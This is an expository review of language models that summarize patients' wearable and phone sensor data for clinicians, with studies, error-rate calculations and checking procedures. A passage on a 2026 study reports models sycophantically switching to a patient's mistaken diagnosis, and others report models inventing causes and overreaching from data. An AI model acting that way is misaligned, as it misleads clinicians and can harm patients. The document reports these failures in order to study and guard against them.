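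Li and colleagues used these sessions to build a model of how experts reach a conclusion. Some experts explore the data and form their own view. Some doubt a claim in the language model's text and look for evidence. Others find something in the text that they had overlooked and go back to the data to examine it. After reaching a conclusion, an expert may reread the text to confirm it, and one who is still confused may ask the participant.

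Using the model to confirm an observation can go wrong. One expert read that the person had told the voice assistant about going out for milk tea and groceries, then checked the model's text to validate this. The model's input included those same chats, so its text could not independently confirm what the expert had read.

### MIND: a dashboard for clinicians

In *MIND*, Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026) designed their system with five mental health experts, three of them psychiatrists, over more than two months. Early versions consisted mainly of charts, which the experts found overwhelming. One expert said clinicians often have about five minutes to review a patient before a session. The final version shows short pieces of text, and one click opens the charts and notes behind each piece.

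MIND works on clinical notes, session transcripts, questionnaire scores and sensor data. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, first reads the material from the last session and proposes questions. It checks whether the available measurements could answer each question and drops the questions they couldn't. MIND uses ordinary statistical tests to look for changes since the last session, and fixed templates to turn the results into sentences. The model also searches the raw data for extreme values and large differences, using a script to fetch the actual numbers. Finally, it combines these facts into statements of fewer than 15 words, labeled "insights" on the dashboard.

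Like the clinicians in the 2023 interviews, the experts wanted no diagnostic language. One objected to a sentence that linked disturbed sleep to "high negative affect and digital rumination". The researchers changed the instructions to favour descriptions of patterns in the data, such as variable bedtimes.

The design would produce a page of insights even for a patient whose month was uneventful, a weakness the paper doesn't discuss. If the tests find no significant change, the model still has instructions to write an insight from the non-significant results. Another step has to produce at least 15 insights, of which the dashboard shows four to six.

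Sixteen licensed clinicians compared MIND with a plain dashboard that showed the same facts in four separate tabs. The patients were simulated. Their sensor and questionnaire data came from students in the GLOBEM dataset who had at least moderate depressive symptoms, and the researchers wrote the notes and interviews with the help of training videos. The clinicians had six minutes to review a different patient on each dashboard, then summarized that patient's condition aloud. They rated both dashboards from 1 to 7.

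| The dashboard... | MIND | Plain dashboard | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| reveals hidden insights | 5.75 | 3.93 | yes |
| supports clinical decisions | 5.68 | 4.62 | yes |
| could save time | 6.25 | 4.69 | yes |
| gives clinically relevant information | 6.13 | 6.13 | no |
| gives trustworthy information | 5.93 | 5.87 | no |

All 16 clinicians preferred MIND, but Zou and colleagues did not grade their spoken summaries, so the study can't show whether MIND helped them understand a patient better. The time-saving rating reflects only the clinicians' impressions, since everyone had six minutes with both dashboards. When Li and colleagues measured time in another study, the model's text slowed people down. I give that measurement more weight than the ratings, although the two systems and their users differ.

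Several clinicians said they trusted MIND because they could open the raw data. One said, "I trust AI fully", which is a reason to study what happens when nobody checks. The participants already viewed AI favourably, with an average attitude score of 8.06 out of 10. The three studies are also not fully independent, because Xuhai Xu is an author of all three papers.

### Diabetes, heart disease and remote monitoring

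Diabetes is an easier test for a language model because clinicians already agree on which measures of glucose to report. A review, *CGM Data Analysis 2.0* (2025), describes a study by Healey and colleagues in which GPT-4 computed these standard measures and summarized patients' glucose data. Clinicians confirmed that the analyses were accurate and safe. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) compared a model's explanations of glucose data with clinicians' explanations. It recommends such a tool as a supplement for explaining data to patients, with clinicians responsible for the interpretation. It did not measure workload or patient outcomes and calls for studies of both.

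*Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) stays close to the original design, giving professionals in cardiac risk reduction both written summaries and a conversational interface. Two other recent systems change who asks the questions or which questions can be answered. In *VitalDiagnosis* (2026), a system for remote monitoring of chronic disease, an unusual reading prompts a model to ask the patient a few questions, in a process that also involves the clinician. This could capture the circumstances while the patient still remembers them. *GLOSS* (2025) lets users ask open-ended questions and retrieves the raw phone and watch records to answer them, so a clinician could also ask about the time of day.

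### A procedure for questioning the model

None of these studies tested a complete procedure for clinicians using a chat program. The steps below draw on what participants did and the weaknesses researchers found.

1. Look at the plots first. A spreadsheet can draw them in a few minutes. Write down two or three things you would ask the patient about anyway, so that you can see later what the model has added.
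2. Ask for observations with dates and values, and leave interpretation for later. In 2023, about a quarter of GPT-4's responses contained at least one wrong number, and a claim with a date is quick to check. Tell the model that it may answer "nothing unusual".
3. Ask what is missing. The answer should list the days without data, the measurements that would have helped, and any observation that depends on only a few days. Li and colleagues noticed that models tend not to question the data unless someone tells them to, and offer an explanation regardless.
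4. Ask for rival explanations of each observation that matters. Request at least one that involves the device and one that involves ordinary life, along with the information that would distinguish between them.
5. Add clinical context, such as a bereavement or a change of medication, and ask which explanations it makes more or less likely.
6. Take the result to the patient as a question. "Your watch recorded three short nights from the 8th. Does that match what you remember?" leaves room for the watch to be wrong.

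Li and colleagues warn that even a list of possible explanations can influence what an expert thinks might have happened. If the model suggests four explanations and the true one isn't among them, the clinician may be less likely to think of it. The notes from the first step help prevent this, as does asking the patient an open question before raising any of the model's suggestions.

All six steps take longer than the five minutes many clinicians have. In that time, it seems best to look at the plots, ask the model for a few dated observations, check one or two of them and raise those with the patient. The clinician can leave rival explanations for later, because the patient may be able to explain the observations quickly.

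### When to hold context back

The order of the steps matters because context can determine the answer. In classification experiments by Englhardt and colleagues, GPT-4 classified as many as 89 of the 90 cases as depressed when the prompt included the official criteria for depression, although half of the cases were not. Describing the disorder was enough to produce this result, even though the prompt did not state that anyone was depressed.

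The sample explanation with the 55,755 steps came from a prompt that included these criteria, so the explanation's final "yes" carried almost no information about the student. The prompt may also be why GPT-4 linked so many of its observations to symptoms.

Language models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) measured this in medical diagnosis. Nine models played the clinician, while a patient pressed a mistaken diagnosis over three turns. On average, the models changed their leading diagnosis to the patient's in 23.2% of cases, and in 32.1% when the mistaken diagnosis closely resembled the correct one. All nine were sycophantic to some degree, including the two that did best, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so the problem persists in newer models.

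That study tested patients' beliefs about a diagnosis, so its percentages don't apply directly to a clinician's suspicion about a sleep record. The risk could be greater with clinicians, because their suspicions are usually plausible and so resemble the close cases, where the models most often deferred to the patient's belief. Sensor data also leave more room for agreement, because a short night's sleep is consistent with almost any explanation.

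A false fact can also mislead a model, as the wrongly guessed heart rate did in the example from Yang and colleagues. A clinician repeating something from memory should say so in the prompt or check it first.

But withholding all context would also cause errors. If the model doesn't know that a patient works nights, it may describe ordinary daytime sleep as a disturbance. The best rule is probably to separate what the model needs to interpret the data from what the clinician hopes or fears the data will show. Night shifts, a wheelchair, a trip across time zones or a new watch belong in the first prompt. A diagnosis, a suspicion or the expected effect of a treatment can wait until the clinician has saved the model's first answer.

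If the answer changes after the clinician adds a suspicion to the prompt, the clinician should ask which dates and values support the new answer. A stricter test is to enter the same table in two separate conversations and state opposite suspicions, for example that the patient is improving in one and getting worse in the other. If the model's answers support both suspicions, they are not evidence for either.

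The following case is invented. A psychiatrist has a patient's data from 17 February to 16 March. The patient started an antidepressant on 3 March, and the psychiatrist would like to know if it is helping. A poor query would be:

> He started an antidepressant on 3 March. Can you see his sleep improving since then?

The model replies that he slept an average of 364 minutes a night before that date and 400 minutes from then on, and calls this an encouraging response to treatment. Both averages are correct. A better query leaves out the drug:

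> Did his sleep change during this month? If so, give the date of the change, the average before and after it, and the number of nights in each period. Suggest three explanations, including one unrelated to his health. If the change is within his normal variation, say so.

Now the model dates the change to 27 February, with an average of 350 minutes over the 10 nights before it and 400 over the 18 nights after. It lists a change in working hours, recovery from an illness and a quieter bedroom as possible causes. The improvement started four nights before the first tablet, so the drug can't have caused it. The first query didn't show this because it split the month at the date the psychiatrist had supplied. When the psychiatrist asks what changed at the end of February, the patient says his night shifts had ended.

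### Follow-up queries with no answer in the data

Some of the errors that clinicians saw in the 2023 interviews occurred when GPT-4 gave wrong answers to follow-up questions that the data could not answer. Englhardt and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but a conversation can easily lead to such questions, because after asking what happened and when, it is natural to ask why.

Whether a query has an answer depends on what kind of query it is and on what the table contains. For a table of daily totals like the one in the interviews, the limits are roughly these:

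| Kind of query | Example | What the table can support |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Which three nights were the shortest? | A complete answer, if no nights are missing |
| Comparison | Did she walk less at weekends? | An answer based on only eight weekend days |
| Association | Do short nights come before inactive days? | A count of how often they did, but no cause |
| Time of day | When did she go to bed? | No answer without a bedtime column |
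| Symptoms | What triggers her panic attacks? | No answer without dated records of the attacks |
| Reasons | Why did she stay at home on the 12th? | Only guesses |
| Forecast | Will she sleep better next month? | Only guesses |

Two uses the clinicians imagined, finding the triggers of panic attacks and forecasting improvement, are in the lower half of this table. Both questions could become partly answerable if the patient kept a symptom diary, which is another reason to include diary entries.

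These wrong answers are more dangerous than a misquoted step count. A clinician can check a step count against the table in seconds, but if the model invents a reason why the patient stayed home one day, the table has no entry to check it against. The invented reason is also worded as confidently as the earlier answers, several of which the clinician may have just checked and found correct. If it goes into the notes, a colleague could later mistake it for something the patient said.

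Developers have started to build safeguards against this. MIND checks for unanswerable questions before any analysis, although Zou and colleagues did not test how well that step works on its own. Ask Coach, the Fitbit feature that Winslow and colleagues describe, is also meant to decline such questions. Englhardt and colleagues thought the most promising solution was to let the model query a database and use tools for its calculations. This would help with some questions, because a program that requests a bedtime column will fail visibly if there isn't one, but it would not help much with questions about reasons, which need no calculation.

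In an ordinary chat program, the clinician has to do the screening. One way is to put a preliminary question before any follow-up that goes beyond a lookup:

> Which columns and dates would you need to answer the next question? Are they all in the table? Do not answer the question yet.

The model's output may still include a claim that the data are sufficient, but it now has to name a column, so the clinician can check whether that column exists and measures the right thing. If the output lists "time at home" as evidence of loneliness, for example, the clinician can stop there and ask the patient.

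## Checking the numbers the model cites

Englhardt and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-4 correctly referenced numerical data 75% of the time. This figure is the share of responses in which every number and date matched the data, so GPT-4 must have got individual numbers right far more often than 75% of the time. But a conversation contains several responses, and the chance that all of them are free of such errors is much lower than 75%.

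### The 480 graded responses

The researchers used almost the same prompt as in their interviews with clinicians. The tables again came from students who had scored above 5 on the PHQ-4, this time because their records seemed most likely to contain trends and anomalies. GPT-4, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and the retrained GPT-3.5 each wrote eight responses to every table, or 120 per model.

Fifteen adults graded them for a $20 gift card each. The researchers had found them through fliers on a university campus and word of mouth, and they needed no knowledge of mental health. Each person graded 32 responses to a single table, eight from each model in random order, with the table and plots of every measurement to hand. They answered four yes-or-no questions about each response:

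1. Does it include numbers?
2. Do the numbers match the data?
3. Does it identify specific trends?
4. Do the trends match the data?

One wrong number or date was enough for a "no" to the second question. The instructions gave the examples of a response that listed the shortest distance travelled as 127 metres when the table had 1,270, and one that dated the longest sleep to 9 May when the plot showed 2 June. Trends only had to be "plausibly consistent" with the data.

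GPT-4 did best, with scores above 75%. PaLM 2 was slightly better at guessing who was depressed and also described trends often, but it was less likely to get all of them right or to cite numbers.

Graders also had to answer "no" to the second question when a response contained no numbers. Englhardt and colleagues later say that 25% of GPT-4's responses contained at least one numerical error, but that figure may include responses with no numbers. If 6 of the 120 responses had no numbers, for instance, then 24 of the other 114 had an error, or 21%.

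The graders may also have made mistakes. Fifteen people graded 32 responses each, which exactly covers the 480 responses, so each response apparently had one grader. The study reports no second grading to show how often graders agreed. The instructions estimated one and a half to two minutes per response. The sample response in the paper cites ten dated measurements. At that pace, a grader would have 9 to 12 seconds to find each one in a table of 448 cells, even without checking the trends. I suspect that hurried graders miss more errors than they wrongly flag, in which case GPT-4's true score was somewhat lower.

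### From whole responses to single numbers

If each number in a response has the same chance *p* of being right and errors are independent, a response with ten numbers is completely right with probability *p*¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.75 gives a per-number accuracy of 0.75^(1/10), or about 97%. Ten is only a guess at the typical count, because it comes from a sample response to a different prompt. Counting each of the nine dates in that sample as a separate item raises the estimate to 98.5%.

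The same calculation shows how quickly small error rates add up:

| Per-number accuracy | One response with 10 numbers is all correct | Five responses with 50 numbers are all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 97.2% | 75% | 24% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The right-hand column applies to a session in which a clinician asks for an explanation and then asks four follow-up questions. With the 2023 version of GPT-4, only about one such session in four would have had no wrong numbers. For 19 sessions out of 20 to have none, the model could get no more than about one number in a thousand wrong. The five-response figure also assumes that follow-up answers are as accurate as first explanations, but nobody graded the follow-up answers.

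The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because a model that reads the wrong row gets several numbers wrong together. GPT-4's per-number accuracy would have been 97.5% if each of its 30 failed responses contained exactly one wrong number out of ten, and 87.5% if each contained five. The graders recorded only a pass or a fail, so their results fit either case. A clinician who finds one wrong number should check all the others in that response.

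The 75% figure is uncertain. If the 120 responses were independent, the usual 95% interval would be 0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 120), or 67% to 83%. But the responses came in groups of eight, and each group covered one table and had one grader. A lenient grader or a table full of gaps would shift the results of the whole group. If results within a group had a correlation of 0.2 (a value chosen for illustration), the interval would widen to roughly 63% to 87%.

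Response-level accuracy is also a poor way to compare products, because it favors products that cite fewer numbers. If each number is right 97.2% of the time, a response with three numbers is completely right 92% of the time. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 92% of its summaries contain no errors, even if its product were no more accurate than GPT-4 was in 2023. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know how many numbers an average response contains.

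### What newer models get wrong

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) provides evidence on models from 2025. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues tested 17 models on emergency department vital signs from the records of 200 patients, each with 1 to 50 sets of readings. Ordinary software computed the correct answers, and a model's answer had to match exactly. They report 1,624 questions, but their counts by type add up to 1,424.

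The questions were of four types:

- **Retrieval:** finding one value, such as the heart rate at a given time.
- **Arithmetic:** a calculation of one to three steps, such as mean arterial pressure from the two blood pressure values.
- **Comparison:** finding when a reading was highest or lowest, or when it first crossed a threshold.
- **Aggregation:** counting how many readings met a condition.

The table shows results for six of the models on records in a structured format with labelled fields, the closest of the three formats to a table of self-tracking data.

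| Model | Retrieval | Arithmetic | Comparison | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 97.3% | 86.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 100% | 97.2% | 94.3% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 96.0% | 93.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 79.2% | 63.5% | 41.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | 97.5% | 71.3% | 1.6% | 15.9% |

The good models almost always find a value when the question gives its exact location. In an explanation of a patient's month, "249 minutes asleep on 10 May" requires only this kind of lookup. "Her shortest night was 10 May" requires a comparison, and "she slept under five hours on six nights" requires aggregation, which GPT-5 got wrong about one time in five. A clinician with little time should therefore check comparisons and counts before single values.

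GPT-5 scored lower on comparison than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini. Exact matching may account for part of this, since two readings can tie for the highest and a model that names the time of the other one would be marked wrong. For nearly all the models, the hardest comparison was finding when a value first fell below a threshold, as in a therapist's question "When did he first sleep less than five hours?"

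Wording made a large difference. When Nguyen and colleagues presented the same readings in the style of clinical notes, GPT-5 fell to 72.2% on comparison and 62.2% on aggregation. They then varied one feature at a time and found that abbreviations and missing units caused most of the errors, while punctuation and the order of the measurements hardly mattered. This supports writing column headings out in full, as in "minutes asleep" instead of "slp".

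Extra medical training often made models worse with numbers. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with such training, scored 1.6% on comparison, while the original scored 63.5%. MediPhi, another medical model, scored 22% on arithmetic, down from 75.8% for the model it was built from. Two medical models whose training included step-by-step reasoning did beat their original on comparison and aggregation. A clinic therefore can't assume that a medical model reads tables well.

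These scores may not hold for a month of watch data. The arithmetic questions had at most three steps, while averaging 28 nights takes 27 additions and a division. Later models may also do better than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. The exact percentages matter less than the order of difficulty, which was similar for most of the stronger models.

### Letting the model run code

A model that writes and runs a program doesn't have to do the sums in text. Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents*, tested this with Google's Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA). In a repeating loop, the model writes a plan, runs a short Python program or a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next.

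The researchers compared PHIA with two simpler methods. In one, the model wrote a single program and could not revise it. In the other, the model received the whole table in its prompt, as in the original design with GPT-4, along with a few worked examples. All three methods answered 4,000 questions, for example about the user's average deep sleep over the previous two weeks. PHIA was right 84% of the time, the single program 74% and the table in the prompt 22%.

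The 22% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 75%, because the tasks differed. GPT-4 could choose which facts to mention, and it mostly quoted single cells. The PHIA questions often needed a calculation, and answers had to be correct to two decimal places, so 2.53 was wrong if the true value was 2.54. PHIA also ran on Gemini Ultra 1.0, an early model, so the 22% is weak evidence of how well a 2026 model would read a table. But the agent scored 62 percentage points higher than the approach that put the table in the prompt, and with a gap that large, I expect code to keep some advantage for long calculations.

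The test was narrower than its 4,000 questions might suggest. Two experts wrote templates, and software filled in the measurements and periods. The questions drew on data from four artificial users, whose records came from a generator trained on 30,000 real ones. Merrill and colleagues made the test more realistic by copying the patterns of missing data found in real records.

Google has also tried training a model specifically for the task. *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PH-LLM, a version of Gemini with additional training on personal health data. *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model*, which describes the same system, reports tests of personalized insights and recommendations, expert knowledge, and how well the model predicts people's ratings of their own sleep. The tests of insights and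 recommendations used 857 case studies written with experts.

*Uncertainty-aware federated temporal learning with explainable LLM-based coaching* (Chembakassery, Nair and Prassanna, 2026) summarizes PH-LLM's results on reasoning benchmarks as equal to or better than human experts'. But a model can pass an exam on sleep medicine and still misquote a patient's bedtime. In *Advancing personal health and wellness insights with AI*, Google Research calls PH-LLM and PHIA complementary, with PH-LLM supplying context and PHIA the calculations. Its later *The anatomy of a personal health agent* describes a system of several agents, on the grounds that averaging a month of sleep and advising someone how to sleep better take different skills.

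GPT-4 handled glucose data well in the study by Healey and colleagues, but these data are well suited to analysis with code because the standard measures have fixed definitions. "Time in range", for example, normally means the share of readings between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, so a programmer can write the formula once and test it. "Time at home" and "sedentary minutes" have no comparable definitions, so good results with glucose may not carry over to a psychotherapist's table.

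### Errors that remain when the arithmetic is right

Merrill and colleagues call the numerical results of PHIA's code "factual". The calculation is reliable, but the model still selects which column and dates to use and interprets the question. If it makes a mistake in any of these steps, the code will calculate correctly but won't answer the question that was asked.

Suppose a therapist asks on Thursday 14 March how much a patient slept last week. These invented records show the minutes asleep and the minutes awake in bed for each night:

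| Night | Asleep | Awake in bed |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 4 March | 420 | 30 |
| Tue 5 March | 410 | 25 |
| Wed 6 March | 400 | 35 |
| Thu 7 March | 390 | 30 |
| Fri 8 March | no record | no record |
| Sat 9 March | 330 | 40 |
| Sun 10 March | 300 | 50 |
| Mon 11 March | 310 | 45 |
| Tue 12 March | 320 | 40 |
| Wed 13 March | 330 | 55 |

A program could reasonably or unreasonably compute any of the following:

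| What the program averages | Result |
|---|---|
| Minutes asleep, Monday to Sunday, recorded nights only | 375 |
| Minutes asleep, the last seven nights, recorded nights only | 330 |
| Minutes in bed, Monday to Sunday, recorded nights only | 410 |
| Minutes asleep, Monday to Sunday, with the missing night as zero | 321 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, yet the highest and lowest results differ by almost an hour and a half. The first two rows use fair interpretations of "last week", but the third uses the wrong column and the fourth counts a night with missing data as zero sleep. If the answer is only "He averaged 330 minutes last week", the therapist cannot tell which calculation produced it.

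The evaluation of PHIA suggests that more planning does little to prevent a model from using the wrong data or misreading the question. Seven data scientists, who averaged nine years' experience analysing wearable data, reviewed 595 responses without knowing which system had produced them. They rated PHIA's code higher overall than the single program and found fewer invented details. But PHIA had no significant advantage in choosing the right columns or time frame, or in interpreting the question.

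The loop helped more with crashes. Among responses that used code, 19% of PHIA's contained a program that stopped with an error message, compared with 40% for the single program. PHIA recovered in 11.4% of cases by reading the message and trying again. A program that averages the wrong column produces no error message, so nothing prompts the model to try again.

Missing data could have distorted a percentage in one of PHIA's own sample answers. Asked how to feel more awake during the day, PHIA computed an average of 446 minutes of sleep and reported less than seven hours on 30% of nights. It calculated the percentage by dividing the number of short nights by the number of rows in the table. In Pandas, the Python library that PHIA uses, a blank cell does not count as a short night, but its row still counts towards the total. With 30 rows, 9 short nights and 6 blanks, the program would report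 30%, although the person slept less than seven hours on 9 of 24 recorded nights, or 37.5%. The average skips blanks, so the two figures could cover different sets of nights. Both are correct if the table had no blanks, but a reader can't tell from the answer whether it had any.

A number can also match the model's input even when the input is wrong. Chembakassery and colleagues report a faithfulness score of 0.87 for a coaching model that worked from summaries of a person's activities. The program that recognized those activities was right only 68% of the time when tested on later data, so a sentence could agree with the summary and still name the wrong activity.

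### How closely the tests resemble real questions

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that anyone can run a model on. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, examined eight that involve personal health data, including PHIA's. Three concern glucose and range from 30 to 360,600 questions. Of the 27,801 questions the reviewers could sort by type, 86.6% asked for a value, a total, an average or a trend. The share rises to 99.5% with comparisons and correlations included.

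About 0.2% of the questions concerned data quality. They were mostly isolated, such as how often a glucose sensor had disconnected, and did not test whether the model then accounted for the gap. The reviewers argue that tests should cover whether a system can compute average sleep, whether it checks that there are enough sleep data for a reliable answer, and whether it tells the user how to get more if there aren't.

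The small percentages are approximate. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the questions, and it was 90% accurate on the quarter they checked. With one label in ten wrong, the true share of a category reported at 0.2% could easily be several times larger or smaller. Calculations dominate too strongly for such errors to be the cause.

They also found that benchmark questions differ from the questions people ask about their own data. Some used terms like "std" (for standard deviation) where most people would speak of fluctuation. Others combined several conditions, such as one asking for the total calories burned during the last five runs within the past 30 days. People tend to start with a simple or vague question and refine it, but every reusable benchmark allowed only one turn. Most of the data were artificial or came from existing collections. A few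 questions made no sense, such as one in PHIA's set that asks on how many days the user slept 519 minutes or less "today".

The review looked at people asking about themselves and excluded clinical tasks such as diagnosis. Some of its criticisms matter less for clinicians, who may well ask for a median. But the single-turn format is a serious gap for clinicians too, because follow-up queries are central to this design. The emphasis on questions with one right answer is also a serious gap, because the 2023 interviews began with an open request for anything worth discussing. The nearest equivalents among PHIA's 172 open-ended questions were 11 requests for a summary and 7 for anomalies.

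A benchmark score therefore indicates how well a model calculates when given a precise question. It probably overstates how often the numbers will be right in a real conversation, where the question is vaguer and the model chooses which facts to cite. A clinic can run its own small test by writing ten questions about an old, anonymized table, working out the answers in a spreadsheet, and asking the model the questions one after another in a single conversation.

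### A procedure for checking the numbers

The check is much quicker if the numbers arrive in a form that a spreadsheet can read. After the explanation, the clinician can add:

> List every number in your explanation on a separate line, with the date, the exact column name and the value. For an average or a count, give the column, the first and last date, and how many days had data. Remove any claim you cannot support this way.

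The clinician pastes the list into a second sheet next to the original table, with dates in column A, column names in B and the claimed values in C. If the table is in a sheet called "Data", with the dates in its first column and headings in its first row, this formula fetches the true value for a table of 28 days and 16 columns:

`=INDEX(Data!$A$1:$P$29, MATCH(A2, Data!$A$1:$A$29, 0), MATCH(B2, Data!$A$1:$P$1, 0))`

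Copying the formula down the sheet checks all single-day claims at once. The example below uses the two sample days from April 2019 and invented claims.

| Date | Column | Claimed | In the table | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Steps | 11,430 | 11,430 | none |
| 29 April | Minutes asleep | 360 | 306 | two digits swapped |
| 30 April | Active minutes | 150 | 176 | value from the day before |
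| 30 April | Minutes asleep | 0 | nan | gap reported as zero |

The formula has to look up the date and the column together. Searching the table only for the number 150 would pass the third claim, because 150 appears one row higher. Missing values also need a word like "nan" in the cell, because Excel returns a zero for an empty cell and the fourth claim would then count as a match.

Software for a larger clinic could extract the numbers from the text, but a simple search pattern can misread them. Nguyen and colleagues used such a pattern on their models' answers, which suited questions with a single numerical answer. In a full explanation, the same pattern would split "55,755 steps" into 55 and 755 and read the date 2019-05-11 as 2019 followed by two negative numbers. It is easier to ask for the list and then skim the explanation for any number missing from the list. The skim is needed because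 a model can list the right value and print a different one in its text.

Clinicians need to recalculate averages and counts. In a spreadsheet, AVERAGE skips empty cells and cells with text, COUNT gives the number of days with data, and COUNTIF can count the nights below a threshold. For the invented patient above, AVERAGE over the nights from 4 to 10 March gives 375 minutes and COUNT gives 6. If the model reports 321, it probably counted the missing night as zero. A difference of a minute or so is usually due to rounding.

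When the model runs code, the clinician should have it print which column and dates it used, how many rows it included and how it handled blanks. Someone who can't read Python can still check those four items against the question. The clinician can also ask for the same figure over just three days, including one with a gap in the data, and work it out by hand to compare.

When the model cites an extreme, a matching value doesn't prove the claim. "Her shortest night was 10 May, with 249 minutes" can pass the formula even if she slept 190 minutes on the 17th. The quickest check is to look for the lowest point on the plot, and the spreadsheet's MIN and MAX functions can settle close cases. Englhardt and colleagues similarly point out that an outlier named by the model is often easy for the user to see too. The plot can also show striking days that the explanation leaves out, which checking the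 cited numbers would miss.

A clinician with only a few minutes should check the claims they intend to raise with the patient, and can leave unchecked claims out of the session and the notes. A spot check offers little protection, because if one of ten claims is wrong, checking two at random will find it only 20% of the time.

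## Checking the interpretation

An explanation can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. "She slept 249 minutes on 10 May" may match the table but be followed by a claim that the short night was a symptom. A clinician can't check that claim against the table, because the table doesn't record what the short night meant.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, use the term epistemic overreach for an explanation that implies more than the data can justify. Such an explanation might still be true. If a model attributes a bad night to stress, the patient may well have been stressed, but step and sleep data give no grounds for saying so.

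### GPT-4's sample response

The GPT-4 sample response that Englhardt and colleagues reproduce has this problem throughout. Readers can't check its numbers because GLOBEM's data protection rules kept the team from publishing the full table behind it, but suppose the numbers are all correct.

| What GPT-4 cited | What it suggested |
|---|---|
| 55,755 steps on 11 May, 2,050 on 20 May | changes in energy or mood |
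| 1,240 minutes at home on 12 May, 5 on 19 May | social withdrawal or lack of interest |
| 819 minutes of screen time on 21 May, 138 on 19 May | a changing need for distraction or communication |
| 1,402 sedentary and 38 active minutes on 20 May | fatigue or lack of energy |
| 249 minutes asleep on 10 May, 679 on 12 May | disturbed sleep, a symptom of depression |
| Location entropy of 0 on most days | limited exploration or lack of interest |
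| Calls of varying length, with little data | fluctuating social interactions |

GPT-4 treated both high and low values as possible symptoms. It read large swings in steps, sleep and phone use as possible signs of trouble, and it read the location figure the same way even though that figure hardly changed. It took a long day at home as a possible sign of withdrawal but did not count the day with only 5 minutes at home as evidence against withdrawal. It is hard to think of a month of data that would have looked healthy when read this way. The sedentary figure is not evidence of fatigue, because it includes nighttime hours.

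GPT-4 also went through the table one column at a time and did not connect neighbouring days. The student slept about four hours on 10 May, walked some forty kilometres on 11 May, and on 12 May slept more than eleven hours and spent most of the day at home. That could be a long hike with an early start, followed by a rest. This is also a guess, but it would explain four of the extreme values at once.

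GPT-4 hedged most of its suggestions with "could" or "might". It gave its best guess, "Yes", and then ended with a warning that only a professional can diagnose depression. The cautious wording doesn't fix the reasoning. As Zhu and colleagues point out, "may suggest stress" still overreaches if nothing in the data concerns stress.

### How diagnostic criteria tilt the answer

GPT-4's prompt included the criteria for depression from the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders. They require at least five symptoms within the same two weeks, one of which must be depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The table had no column for mood or interest, so GPT-4 inferred them from other columns. For example, it took long hours at home as a possible lack of interest.

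With these criteria in the prompt, GPT-4 labelled up to 98.9% of the balanced test cases as depressed, and Englhardt and colleagues reported an accuracy of 51.1%. If both figures come from the same run, GPT-4 answered "yes" for all 45 students with symptoms and for 44 of the 45 without. A "yes" would then raise the probability of depression from 50% to 50.6% (45 in 89).

GPT-4 wrote its reasons before each answer. For each of 44 students who had answered "not at all" to every question, it therefore presumably wrote a page of reasons much like the one above, ending in "Yes". A model newer than the 2023 one used here might detect that the table can't satisfy the criteria. Until someone shows that one does, it seems wise to leave the criteria out unless the data include symptoms.

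### An audit of 14,922 explanations

Zhu and colleagues measured how common overreach is, using 829 unusual days from three collections of American student data. The audit included 45 students from StudentLife and 150 from CollegeExperience, both Dartmouth College datasets, and 237 from GLOBEM.

A day counted as unusual if the student's activity, sleep or self-reported mood was at least one standard deviation below their own recent average. This is a low threshold, because if a measurement follows a bell curve, about one day in six falls that far below average by chance. Many of these days may therefore have needed no explanation, but the researchers told the models that the value "deviates substantially" from the student's baseline.

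Each model received data from the unusual day and the two days before it, with one of three levels of evidence. The lowest level had only activity, sleep and mood. The middle level added signals such as phone use, calls and nearby conversation. The highest level added context, which was the student's own classes and deadlines for StudentLife, and location and the university calendar for the other two datasets.

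The researchers also used two prompts. The open prompt asked what might have contributed to the unusual day. The evidence-bounded prompt asked the same question but told the model to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause that the data can't support, treat missing data as missing, separate observation from interpretation, and hedge when the evidence is weak. Running three models on the 829 days, at three levels and with both prompts, produced 14,922 explanations.

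Even the open prompt included mild reminders to separate observation from interpretation and to avoid unwarranted certainty about causes. A clinician who types "Why did she sleep badly?" gives no such reminders, so the audit may understate overreach in ordinary use.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged every explanation by answering 16 yes-or-no questions about it. The score is the share of questions answered "yes":

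EO score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆) / 16

Each x is 1 if Claude found that form of overreach and 0 otherwise. An explanation with 7 of the 16 forms scores 0.438. The questions fall into five groups, and the last column gives each group's average share of "yes" answers under the open prompt, across the three data sets.

| Group | Questions | Examples of overreach | Share marked "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
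| Causes | 3 | naming a cause without support, or treating a coincidence as a cause | 30% to 39% |
| Confidence | 3 | presenting a guess as likely, or drawing a broad conclusion from a few days | 23% to 26% |
| Diagnosis | 3 | inferring a disorder or a state of mind | 17% to 22% |
| Missing context | 3 | ignoring a gap, or assuming circumstances nobody recorded | 2% to 4% |
| Time order | 4 | blaming a later event for an earlier one | almost 0% |

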